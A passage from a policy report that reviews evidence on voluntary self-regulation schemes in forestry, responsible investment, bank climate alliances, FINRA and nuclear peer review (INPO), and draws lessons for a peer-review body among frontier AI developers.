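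One likely reason is that there was little clearing to prevent. The certified forests lost only about 0.1% of their area a year, and early efforts to promote the FSC in Mexico had focused on forests that were already well managed. The estimate is also imprecise. In the matched comparison, certification raised clearing by 0.03 percentage points a year, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The average forest lost 0.11% a year, so the true effect could be anything from a cut of about a quarter to an increase of about four-fifths. Certification may also have improved things that satellites don't record, such as working conditions.

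Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, estimated that FSC certification reduced deforestation in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. They also estimated that it reduced air pollution, as reported by village leaders, by 31%. They compared 67 villages inside certified logging concessions with similar villages inside uncertified ones, and checked whether the rate of forest loss changed more in the certified group after 2006, when most of the certificates began.

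There was also some harm. Gaps inside the forest grew by about 4 square kilometres per village, probably because loggers were taking single trees instead of clearing whole areas. The benefit is also uncertain, because the villages lay in only four certified concessions, the data end two years after most certificates began, and the deforestation result is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

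Blackman and colleagues found only six quantitative studies, including the Indonesian one, that tried to account for well-run forests being more likely to seek certification. Two of the others found that the FSC did not reduce deforestation in Peru or Cameroon. Another looked at Sweden, where landowners can choose between the FSC and the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, the international body that also endorsed CERTFOR. It found that neither scheme reduced breaches of rules protecting forests of high conservation value. So the FSC's advantage over an industry-backed rival in Chile may not hold everywhere.

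American evidence is weaker still. In one study, loggers followed good practice more often when they delivered to an SFI-certified mill. In another, landowners certified by either scheme did more to protect biodiversity than uncertified ones. Neither study accounted for the possibility that these loggers and landowners were more careful to begin with.

### Rewarding good firms or changing weak ones

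A scheme that certifies only well-run forests may give buyers accurate information without saving any trees. It can still be useful, because the reward may keep good owners from lowering their standards, and customers can use the label to avoid wood from uncertified forests. But it does not directly protect the forests in most danger.

Certification costs less for owners who already run their forests well, so it tends to attract them. Archambault puts the certifier's fee at between $5,000 and $75,000, and changing how a company works may cost more. An owner who already meets the standard pays little beyond the fee, while the owner of a badly run forest must also pay for the changes. The reward is often too small to cover these costs. Collins Pine, an Oregon company that began certifying its forests in 1993, could have labelled about half the wood from its two certified sites, but it labelled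 only 5% of its products because so few customers asked for the label.

Auditors' records give some idea of how much certified owners had to change. When a certifier finds a problem, it issues a "corrective action request" that tells the owner what to fix to get or keep the certificate. Blackman and colleagues describe several studies of these requests, with mixed results. In 35 Mexican forests, most of the more than 1,000 requests concerned minor procedural matters. In a random sample of 129 certified forests in 21 countries, most requests required substantial changes on the ground. A request doesn't prove that the owner would have left the problem alone without certification, but it does show whether the owner had to stop logging on a riverbank or update a form. AI companies' auditors could publish similar lists of what they found and what the company fixed.

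Some programmes help uncertified producers reach the standard in stages, much as a coaching cohort would. Little rigorous evidence exists on whether this works, and the six studies that Blackman and colleagues found all tested certification itself. Sample reports a similar arrangement for suppliers under the SFI, in which some timber companies set up networks of preferred loggers and landowners who agreed to work to the SFI standard. As with the chemical distributors, this relies on a buyer's power over its suppliers.

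The closest thing to a test comes from southern Mexico, where government agencies offered communities economic and regulatory incentives to get certified, and donors such as the World Bank and the Ford Foundation supported the early efforts. Most communities that own forests, especially smaller ones, lack the capacity to manage them sustainably. Blackman and colleagues analysed the south separately and again found no effect on deforestation, but their sample included only 19 certified forests there. Most of the certificates Mexican forests have obtained since 1996 have lapsed. Much of the early support went to forests that were already among the best managed, so these results don't show that helping weak producers fails.

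## What do financial clubs show about weak enforcement and exit?

Voluntary clubs in finance have done little to change how most of their members invest or lend, though some investors outside the United States did better. The clubs have also struggled to become stricter, because a member that dislikes a new rule can leave. Finance is a good place to study such clubs because researchers can compare what a member promised with the shares it owns or the loans it makes. American stockbrokers, by contrast, must by law join a self-regulatory organisation that can fine them or ban them from the business.

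### The Principles for Responsible Investment

In 2006 a group of large investors launched the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) with support from the United Nations. Signatories promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they choose investments, to act on these issues as shareholders, and to report on their progress. By the end of 2021 nearly 4,000 organisations had signed, with combined assets of over $120 trillion.

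Joining the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) was easy, according to *Why Do Investment Companies Abandon Sustainability?* (Zou, 2023). An investor filled in a form and paid an annual fee. The PRI didn't require any experience of responsible investing, because it wanted a "big tent" in which beginners could learn from others. In 2013 it introduced compulsory annual reports in a standard format, but signatories did not have to get them audited.

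Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, compared the holdings of 684 signatories with those of other investors between 2003 and 2017. They gave each company an ESG score by averaging ratings from up to three agencies, with zero as the average company's score. They then scored each investor by averaging the scores of the companies it held, weighted by the value of each holding. An investor with three-quarters of its money in a company scoring +1 and a quarter in one scoring −1 would get 0.5.

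Outside the United States, signatories scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than non-signatories. This gap is small, equal to the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 55th if scores follow a bell curve. These signatories also improved by a similar amount after joining, compared with matched investors that had not joined.

American signatories scored no better than other American investors and did not improve after signing. Those that reported no ESG strategy for their shares scored 26% of a standard deviation below non-signatories, or at about the 40th percentile. They tended to have had poor recent returns, to serve ordinary savers and to have joined late.

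Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between countries. American investors attracted more money after signing, while investors elsewhere did not, so Americans had a stronger commercial reason to join. American law was also unclear about whether investors managing other people's money may consider ESG issues. When a British official body confirmed in 2013 that investors there could, British signatories improved relative to other British investors. This is one event in one country, but it suggests that some members fail to keep their promises because they fear legal trouble, which more coaching would not fix.

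Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, looked more closely at 448 American funds whose managers pick shares themselves. In the six quarters after signing, the funds' quarterly net inflow rose by 4.9% of their assets, or about $49 million for a $1 billion fund. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that this estimate may be too high, because a better-controlled study of a different sustainability label found an effect of only 1.1% per quarter.

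The funds' ESG scores did not improve. Managers did not buy more of the highly rated companies or sell more of the poorly rated ones, and the companies they held had slightly more scandals than before. Only the funds that Kim and Yoon classed as driven by quantitative models showed a small improvement.

ESG ratings are a crude measure of what a fund does. In Kim and Yoon's data, ratings from two of the main agencies had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means perfect agreement. A manager could make an honest effort by one agency's standards and get no credit from another. However, the funds did not improve on any of the three sets of ratings that Kim and Yoon tried. A manager might also have kept its shares and pressed companies privately to improve. Gibson Brandon and colleagues looked at American signatories that reported doing this and found no better scores in later years.

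*Active First Movers vs. Late Free‑Riders?* (Bauckloh, Schaltegger and colleagues, 2021) found a more favourable result. It studied signatories that are themselves listed companies, and used ratings of their own business instead of their shareholdings. Signatories improved more than similar financial firms that had not signed, but late joiners improved much less than early ones. Adverse selection could explain this gap, since the first members joined before the label was worth much, while later ones could see that it attracted customers.

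### Minimum requirements and delisting

In 2018 the PRI began requiring each investor to have, at a minimum, a responsible investment policy covering more than half its assets, staff to carry out the policy, and oversight by senior managers. In IR Impact's *Maintaining responsible investment standards* (2018), the PRI acknowledged that some investors had joined "without any real commitment to the principles". It had put 185 signatories on a watch list.

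Signatories on the list got two years of help before they faced expulsion ("delisting"). PRI staff offered one-to-one sessions, agreed a plan with each investor and provided materials. This resembles a coaching programme with a deadline, although the coaches worked for the PRI rather than for leading investors.

Most of the signatories complied. Fiona Reynolds, then the PRI's chief executive, reported in 2020 that the first group had 165 signatories. The PRI delisted five for failing the requirements, and another 23 left or were removed for other reasons, such as not submitting a report. Reynolds puts the success rate at 92% of those the PRI had worked with. With 28 gone, at most 137 of the 165 (83%) could have met the requirements and stayed, so the 92% probably leaves out some of those that left.

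PRI figures up to September 2024 show a similar pattern. Of the 389 signatories the PRI had worked with, 87% went on to comply and seven were delisted. Those seven together managed less than $17 billion, a tiny fraction of the total. The second largest, the French private bank BPE, blamed its delisting on a legal technicality about who owned its clients' shares, according to IPE. In 2025 the PRI announced that it would delist no signatories that year for missing the requirements, and reported that investors had completed 98% of compulsory submissions (PRI, 2025).

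So help combined with a threat got most laggards to meet the requirements, but the requirements were easy to meet. An investor could satisfy all three by writing a policy and naming the people responsible for it, without selling any shares. It also reported on its own compliance. The studies by Gibson Brandon and colleagues and by Kim and Yoon use data that end in 2017 and 2018, too early to show whether the requirements changed what signatories own.

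The threat was also easy to escape. The PRI accountability rules let a signatory withdraw at any point in the two years and promise not to identify it as having failed, so only firms that neither comply nor withdraw face public embarrassment. Zou notes that signatories often withdraw during the process instead of waiting for the PRI to remove them. They seldom announce it, and many continue to advertise their commitment to sustainable investing.

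### Who leaves, and what they do next

Between 2009 and 2021, the PRI lost more than 1,100 signatories that together managed $10 trillion. To find out why, Zou followed 1,280 mutual fund companies that had signed, and 125 of them left while still in business. Departures jumped around the time standard reports became compulsory. Companies left sooner if their returns or ESG scores were getting worse, or if they had fewer resources or less support from the PRI.

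After leaving, companies put more money into "sin" industries and into companies with more ESG scandals. The departing companies' returns improved, and from the second year they attracted more money. Zou concludes that membership had kept them from investments they wanted to make, so it is more than a label.

Zou's result and Kim and Yoon's could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Signing may change nothing for the average fund but still restrict the few that most want to buy shares the PRI's supporters would object to. Zou's result could also arise because companies that have already decided to buy tobacco shares leave the PRI first to avoid awkward questions. In that case, the decision to buy caused the departure, and membership had not been restraining them.

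A club's average score can rise because weak members leave, even if no member improves. Suppose eight members score 60 for responsible investing and two score 20, for an average of 52. If the club makes its rules stricter and the two weakest members leave, the average rises to 60, and the club can truthfully announce an improvement of 8 points. Anyone evaluating a peer programme therefore needs to keep measuring the firms that leave.

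Compulsory reporting still produced useful information, even though nobody audited the answers. Zou found that companies were least likely to leave if they trained their staff in sustainable investing, checked their reports internally and made a particular department head answerable for results. An outsider could have used companies' answers on these points to judge which promises would last.

The PRI has since decided to cut its reporting questions from 240 to 40 for 2026, according to *PRI slashes reporting burden to preserve code relevance among signatories*. David Atkin, the departing chief executive, said that signatories were overwhelmed by this and other reporting duties, and promised that the assessment would be just as rigorous. It may be, since many of the 240 questions may have been useless. But the PRI depends on fees from its members, so it has an obvious reason to listen when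 they complain about paperwork.

### The Equator Principles

The Equator Principles cover a narrower activity, in which the lender has more control. Ten banks launched them in 2003 for project finance, where a loan for something like a dam or a pipeline is repaid from that project's income. A bank that adopts the Principles sorts projects by how much harm they could do. For the riskier ones, it requires an environmental and social assessment and consultation with the people affected, and it writes conditions into the loan agreement. A borrower that breaks those conditions can lose its funding, a stronger penalty than any the PRI could threaten.

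The usual data on bank lending are a poor test of whether this works. If a bank financed as many dams as before but made each builder treat local villagers better, its number of loans would stay the same.

*Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It studies 59 banking groups that made nearly 40% of the world's syndicated loans (loans funded jointly by several banks) from 2015 to 2022. The main analysis covers the PRI, along with a similar set of principles for banks and a scheme for disclosing climate risks. The paper uses the Equator Principles only to check the main findings against an alternative measure of a bank's commitment.

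On average, banks moved their lending away from high-emission industries. Hale and colleagues found no reliable difference between signatories and other banks.

The study measures emissions by country and industry, so it cannot detect when a bank switches from a dirty steelmaker to a cleaner one or persuades a steelmaker to improve. Hale and colleagues cite other research in which borrowers' environmental performance improved when their lenders supported the disclosure scheme. The Equator Principles could have similar effects.

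A fair test would compare pollution, resettlement and complaints at similar projects with and without an Equator bank among the lenders. Banks' own disclosures are less informative. A report that a bank reviewed 40 high-risk projects shows that it has a review process, but readers also need to know how many projects it changed or turned down.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had stricter written requirements for its members than the PRI did. Banks that joined after its launch in 2021 promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. Within 18 months they had to set interim targets, for 2030 or sooner, and name the industries they would focus on. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

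The alliance had few ways to make its members keep these promises. Members reported on their own progress, and the alliance could remove a bank that failed to report. It was unclear whether a bank that reported honestly but missed its targets would face any penalty.

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used the European Central Bank's confidential records of loans by euro-area banks to test whether members changed their lending. Members could have cut emissions by lending less to polluting firms, or by continuing to lend and pressing those firms to become cleaner.

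To test for the first, Sastry and colleagues used a triple difference, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. Some invented figures show why it is needed:

| Change in lending after the alliance began | Oil and gas | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member banks | −8% | −2% | −6 points |
| Other banks | −7% | −1% | −6 points |

A member bank could correctly say that it had cut its lending to oil and gas by 8%, which was 6 percentage points more than it had cut its other lending. But banks outside the alliance made the same 6-point shift, perhaps because oil companies wanted fewer loans. The difference between members and non-members is −6 − (−6) = 0, so the alliance had no effect in this example.

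The real result was also close to zero. Members cut lending to their targeted industries no more than other banks did, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2.6%. Members also did not charge polluting firms higher interest rates or increase their funding of renewable power projects more than other banks did. An earlier version of the paper by Sastry and colleagues reported that lending to the targeted industries fell, but that members were not responsible for the decline.

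There was no sign of the second kind of change either. Firms that borrowed from members were no more likely to set targets for cutting emissions, and their verified emissions under the European Union's carbon trading system did not fall significantly. Meanwhile, members' ESG ratings rose substantially after they joined.

The paper appeared only three years after the alliance began, and the members' first big targets were for 2030, so some banks may have been planning changes that would take longer. But a bank that intends to lend much less to oil companies by 2030 would normally have started by then. The alliance's members were also, on average, larger and more exposed to polluting industries than other banks, so they had plenty to cut.

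### Softer rules and more departures

Members had begun threatening to leave by September 2022. A UN-backed campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges had set strict targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas, and some American banks worried about the legal risk of accepting them.

The departures began in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas drilling. By the end of January 2025 the six largest American banks had left, and five leading Canadian banks followed within weeks. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some American lawmakers were alleging that membership broke competition law.

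In April the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* describes the main changes:

- Earlier versions of the guidance stated that banks "shall" set targets, which made this compulsory. The new version only recommended it.
- The aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C became "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5 degrees".
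- The alliance dropped the requirement to support the transition to a net-zero economy by 2050.

The campaign group BankTrack pointed out that, from November 2025, banks also no longer had to include their capital markets business in their targets. This business includes helping companies sell bonds, so a bank could meet its lending target by arranging a bond for an oil company instead of lending it money.

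The alliance's chair told Reuters that the new rules better reflected the slow pace of change in the wider economy (Furness (2025), in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*). About 90% of members supported the changes, and the chair hoped that more banks would now join. But Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending and whose membership had given the alliance credibility, left on the day of the announcement because it considered the new rules "watered down".

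In August the alliance's leaders proposed ending membership and turning its guidance into a framework that any bank could use (UNEP FI, 2025). Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025. Its guidance on setting targets remains available. A sister body for asset managers had already suspended its work after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January (ESG Dive, 2025).

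Membership itself had become a burden for the banks because it attracted political attacks and the threat of lawsuits. If Sastry and colleagues are right, the rules had hardly affected the banks' lending, so following them cannot have been much of a burden, and their strictness doesn't explain why the banks left. In the invented example of the lagging developer, this is like the label's value turning negative. A firm in that position does better outside the club even if membership requires nothing of it, so relaxing the rules can't bring it back.

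An AI programme could face the same problem if a government turned against it. It would then do better to keep its standards high for the members that wanted them than to lower them for firms that would leave anyway.

### FINRA's legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the leading AI developers have taken as a model for a standards body, doesn't have to worry about members leaving in protest. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to belong, and a firm that resigns must give up that business. The firm's brokers must also register and pass examinations.

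FINRA's examiners inspect firms regularly, and visit risky ones more often. They can demand documents and question staff under oath. FINRA can bar a broker just for refusing to cooperate, so hiding evidence is seldom a way to avoid punishment. It can order a firm that breaks its rules to repay customers, and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. It can also bar an individual from working for any member firm. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history on its database, BrokerCheck.

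Barring a broker is a far heavier penalty than any the PRI can impose, because the broker has to find another occupation. An investor delisted by the PRI loses the use of its logo but can keep investing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules before they take effect, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties on appeal. A firm that still objects can go to a federal court. This supervision protects members, whom FINRA could otherwise ruin, and the public, since members might persuade FINRA to be lenient.

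Even with these powers, misconduct persists. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's own records to follow financial advisers. Those who had offended before were much more likely than others to offend. Firms often dismissed advisers for misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm, typically one whose other staff also had worse records. Some firms seem to have specialised in hiring such advisers and selling to customers who were unlikely to check.

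Changing employer was another form of exit. The adviser remained under FINRA, but could escape a careful firm's discipline by moving to a careless one. FINRA allowed this unless the offence was serious enough for a bar or a suspension. Someone barred from selling shares may also be able to leave FINRA's reach altogether by selling insurance, which the states regulate.

FINRA's defenders reply that researchers could trace repeat offenders only because FINRA makes firms report misconduct and publishes the results. Few voluntary clubs could be examined so closely. They add that the records include customer complaints that firms settled, sometimes because fighting a weak complaint would have cost more, and that the study doesn't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA. Since 2022, FINRA has also been able to make firms with unusually bad records set aside money that they cannot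 withdraw without its consent.

These are good reasons not to treat the study as proof that FINRA fails. But they don't justify making customers look up an adviser's record when FINRA already has it. A more aggressive regulator could bar more repeat offenders, though it would also end some careers over complaints that were never proved.

### What a voluntary body could copy

A voluntary body can copy any power that its members are willing to accept in a contract, but it needs a statute to exercise power over firms that have not agreed or have left.

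| FINRA's power | Could a voluntary body have it? |
|---|---|
| Inspect members and demand documents | yes, by contract |
| Publish members' breaches | yes, by contract |
| Fine members | yes, but a member may leave instead of paying |
| Expel members | yes, but the firm can stay in business |
| Bar a firm or person from the industry | no, needs a statute |
| Make every firm join | no, needs a statute |
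| Have a public agency approve its rules and hear appeals | no, unless the agency has legal authority to do so |

Members could not make up for weak enforcement by agreeing not to deal with an expelled firm or hire its staff, since that might count as an illegal boycott. A government could partly strengthen enforcement without making membership compulsory, for instance by buying only from members, but it would need some authority to set that condition.

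Statutory powers also bring legal limits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and the court doubted that a private body could do this on its own. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would presumably face the same objection if it could stop a developer from releasing models, so it could not have that power and remain free of government oversight.

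Contracts can still make leaving less attractive. FINRA can discipline brokers for up to two years after they leave, for things they did while registered. A voluntary body could write a similar term into its membership agreement. It could also announce that a firm had resigned during an investigation, which the PRI promises not to do. And it could ask each member for a deposit, which the member would lose if it broke the rules or left to avoid a penalty.

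A developer that had deposited $20 million would pay a $5 million fine rather than leave, provided it still thought membership worth having. The difficulty is getting it to make the deposit. Like the threat of expulsion, a deposit would keep out some firms that want only the label, but also some laggards that might have improved. A voluntary body has no power over firms that stay out, which is the strongest reason for asking a legislature to make membership compulsory.

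## Did peer review make nuclear power safer?

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since their operators began reviewing one another after 1979, and peer review probably helped. It is hard to say how much, because every operator joined the programme and the government tightened its own supervision at the same time.

### How a plant gets its grade

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict new government standards and said that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the utilities founded the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. It now has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, some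 on loan from utilities.

INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and enforces the law. INPO describes its current methods in a part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill also studied INPO, as a possible model for oil companies, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). Together they give this picture of an evaluation:

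1. **Data.** Each plant sends INPO operating data every month. Managers can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, as ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains, and INPO's staff look for signs of decline.
2. **Visit.** About 20 people spend two weeks at the plant. In 2011 a third of a typical team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that visit alone. They watch people work and test control room crews on a simulator. A plant gets a visit about every two years, though some visits now involve a smaller team.
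3. **Grade.** INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. The team may also pass on hunches that it leaves out of the written report.
4. **Disclosure to peers.** Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them the grade of every plant. In 2011, the head of a company with a plant graded 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40% of plants got a 1, and INPO congratulated them at dinner.
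5. **Help.** INPO sends advisers, giving priority to weak plants. If a plant has trouble with a particular maintenance job, the advisers will include someone from a plant that does that job well.
6. **Follow-up.** INPO checks whether the plant has fixed its problems. If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and INPO can finally suspend its membership.
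7. **Insurance.** The utilities' mutual insurer sees the grades and charges more to insure weak plants. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight. As of 2011, none had ever tried.

The last step makes leaving much harder than it was for members of the financial clubs. The visitors also learn from seeing how another plant handles problems like their own. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

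INPO does not publish the grades, arguing that plant staff would be less frank if it did. However, it makes sure that the NRC hears about any breach of federal rules that INPO finds.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known laggard was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

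INPO found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. It evaluated the plant again early, in December 1985, and gave it a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive, so Pate sent a special letter, then a small team to check progress, and in April 1986 he met the two top executives in private. After another early evaluation in October 1986, INPO improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

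On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. The report came from General Electric engineers whom the company that ran the plant had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to the company's managers, without success. In the company's own investigation, employees described rubber band fights, video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

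INPO increased the pressure after the shutdown. It formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. Pate told the board committee that the company's planned changes were unlikely to last because the underlying problem was at headquarters. In September 1987 INPO rated the plant 5 again. In his letter of January 1988, Pate called for senior managers to answer for what had happened and asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

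Several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) called the largest fine in NRC history. The first reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the second until December, according to UCS's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

*Changing Business as Usual* says INPO proved its power at Peach Bottom, and that its concerns prompted the shutdown. In his letter, Pate instead credits the engineers who went to the NRC. INPO had recognised the management problem more than two years earlier, but telling the managers responsible had achieved little. The oil spill commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after its first 5.

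INPO was much more effective once the plant was closed and it could take its case to the board. For an AI programme, this suggests that reviewers need a way to bypass a defensive chief executive. The committees of independent directors in the White House accord could provide one if peer reviewers were allowed to report to them. The outcome at Peach Bottom also depended on insiders who were willing to contact a regulator, and on a regulator that acted within a week.

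### What the evidence can show

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), an in-depth history of INPO, Rees judges its self-regulation a surprising success. Officials told him that before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility was an "island unto itself". Afterwards, utilities came to see a badly run plant as a threat to them all. Rees explains how INPO could change managers' behaviour, but a history of one industry can't show how safe the plants would have been without INPO.

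The safety figures have improved. Plants have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, known as "scrams", than in the 1980s. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows, and INPO gives far fewer plants its lowest grades. But scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level is proving difficult.

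Scrams matter because they put extreme stress on a plant's equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages, most of which begin with a scram, fell after Three Mile Island. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

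Every plant joined INPO at about the same time, so even a fixed-effects analysis could not separate its effect from those of several other national changes. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulation and tougher enforcement after the accident. State regulators also became less willing to let utilities charge customers for some operating costs, which gave utilities another reason to run their plants well. Even the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities and the NRC as well as INPO in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

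A researcher with access to INPO's grades could test whether plants improved after a bad one. But some plants get a bad grade partly through bad luck, and these would tend to do better next time even if the grade had no effect. The researcher would need to compare plants that only just got a 4 with plants that only just avoided one, and there may be too few of either.

### What happened when plants had to compete

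From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Some people feared that the new owners would compromise safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used difference-in-differences to compare these reactors with those still under price regulation, and found that safety improved after the sales.

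Hausman looked at unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. Her individual estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in her data and methods and found much smaller and less significant effects. Hausman has replied. The cautious conclusion is that competition did not make safety noticeably worse.

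This isn't direct evidence about INPO, because both groups of plants belonged to it, but it does suggest that a peer programme can survive competition between its members. Hausman (2014) thinks the new owners took more care because a nuclear plant is very profitable while it runs and loses a lot of money when it stops. She adds that this depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that the owner of a plant about to close for good may have less reason to pay for repairs. Her data can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

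### Would the same conditions hold in AI?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use the examples of aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can help govern AI by drawing on firms' expertise. But INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, had several advantages that an AI programme might lack.

**Nuclear power had few firms.** In 2011, 26 utilities ran all 104 American power reactors, so their chief executives could fit in one room. AI also has few leading developers, which favours peer programmes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, because training the most advanced models takes scarce and expensive chips.

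But those companies are in several countries, including China. INPO's international partner, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, includes Chinese companies, so peer review can cross borders. Even there, American export controls have limited what INPO shares, and AI developers would probably face tighter limits.

It is also hard to get newcomers to join. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit. Many of these firms have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen what INPO can do for them. A new AI developer might also think it too early to join a programme designed by Google and OpenAI.

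**Utilities faced little price competition in INPO's early years.** They weren't competing for customers, so a utility lost nothing by telling another how to maintain a pump, whereas AI developers do compete for customers. Hausman's results suggest that competition needn't defeat a peer programme, but a nuclear operator has a stronger commercial reason to be careful than an AI developer. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram (a rapid reactor shutdown) costs about $10 million. An AI developer that skips a safety test may launch earlier and lose nothing unless something goes wrong.

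A nuclear accident can hurt operators in other countries. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants and hopes for new American ones faded. Under American law, Reddy explains, every operator may also have to help pay for a major accident at someone else's plant. AI developers' reputations are linked too, but they have no comparable duty to pay for one another's accidents. A legislature could create one, which would give Anthropic, for example, a direct financial reason to care how xAI tests its models.

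The NRC, the regulator behind INPO's peer programme, can close nuclear plants. American AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, so a peer programme for them has no equivalent regulator behind it. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the government test models, inspect developers' safety practices and impose any binding penalties itself. A peer programme could work alongside such a regulator, much as INPO works alongside the NRC.

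A good peer programme may also make the government more willing to cut its own oversight. The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. If INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken INPO as well as government oversight.

INPO also had an easier task than AI reviewers would. Reactors stay in one place, come in a small number of designs and produce figures that mean much the same at every plant. AI models change every few months, and developers have no agreed equivalent of a scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) to count. According to Brundage (2026), outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Peer reviewers with inside access could judge better, but they would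 first have to agree on what each grade from 1 to 5 means.

### The offshore oil industry's attempt

In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. A presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO. It warned against putting the institute under the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry lobby group that had opposed stronger safety rules. The API then set up the Center for Offshore Safety.

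The commission thought that the whole oil industry's reputation depended on its worst performers. The government, which controls the seabed, could also refuse companies access to it. But the industry was more fragmented than nuclear power, with global giants, small independents and many contractors. Its technology varied more, and companies worried that inspectors from rival firms would learn their secrets.

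The blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety management and spreading lessons, but says it hasn't gathered enough data. In 2016 the US National Academies called for an independent body with no lobbying role, and suggested separating the Center from the API (*Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*). They also wanted every organisation working offshore to have to join (WorkBoat, *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*). The Center's director replied that it already shared new technology and practices with non-members, and told Oil & Gas Journal, "We'd love for everybody to be a member" (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

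By 2023 the National Academies had concluded that offshore drilling was safer, but Safety+Health reports that they found "little evidence" of companies working together on safety culture. Contractors do at least 80% of offshore work, and SEJ notes that the federal regulator can't make them follow its safety management rules.

Offshore drilling therefore became safer with a much weaker peer body than INPO, probably in part because the government created a new safety regulator and made safety management systems compulsory. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting INPO with safer nuclear plants, which might have improved a good deal after Three Mile Island without it.

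Like oil companies, AI developers have trade secrets and fast-changing technology, but they could still avoid the Center's most obvious handicap by keeping a peer programme separate from their lobbying. INPO does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power, partly because doing so could damage its credibility as a judge of the companies that fund it.

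## Does coaching by better firms transfer practice?

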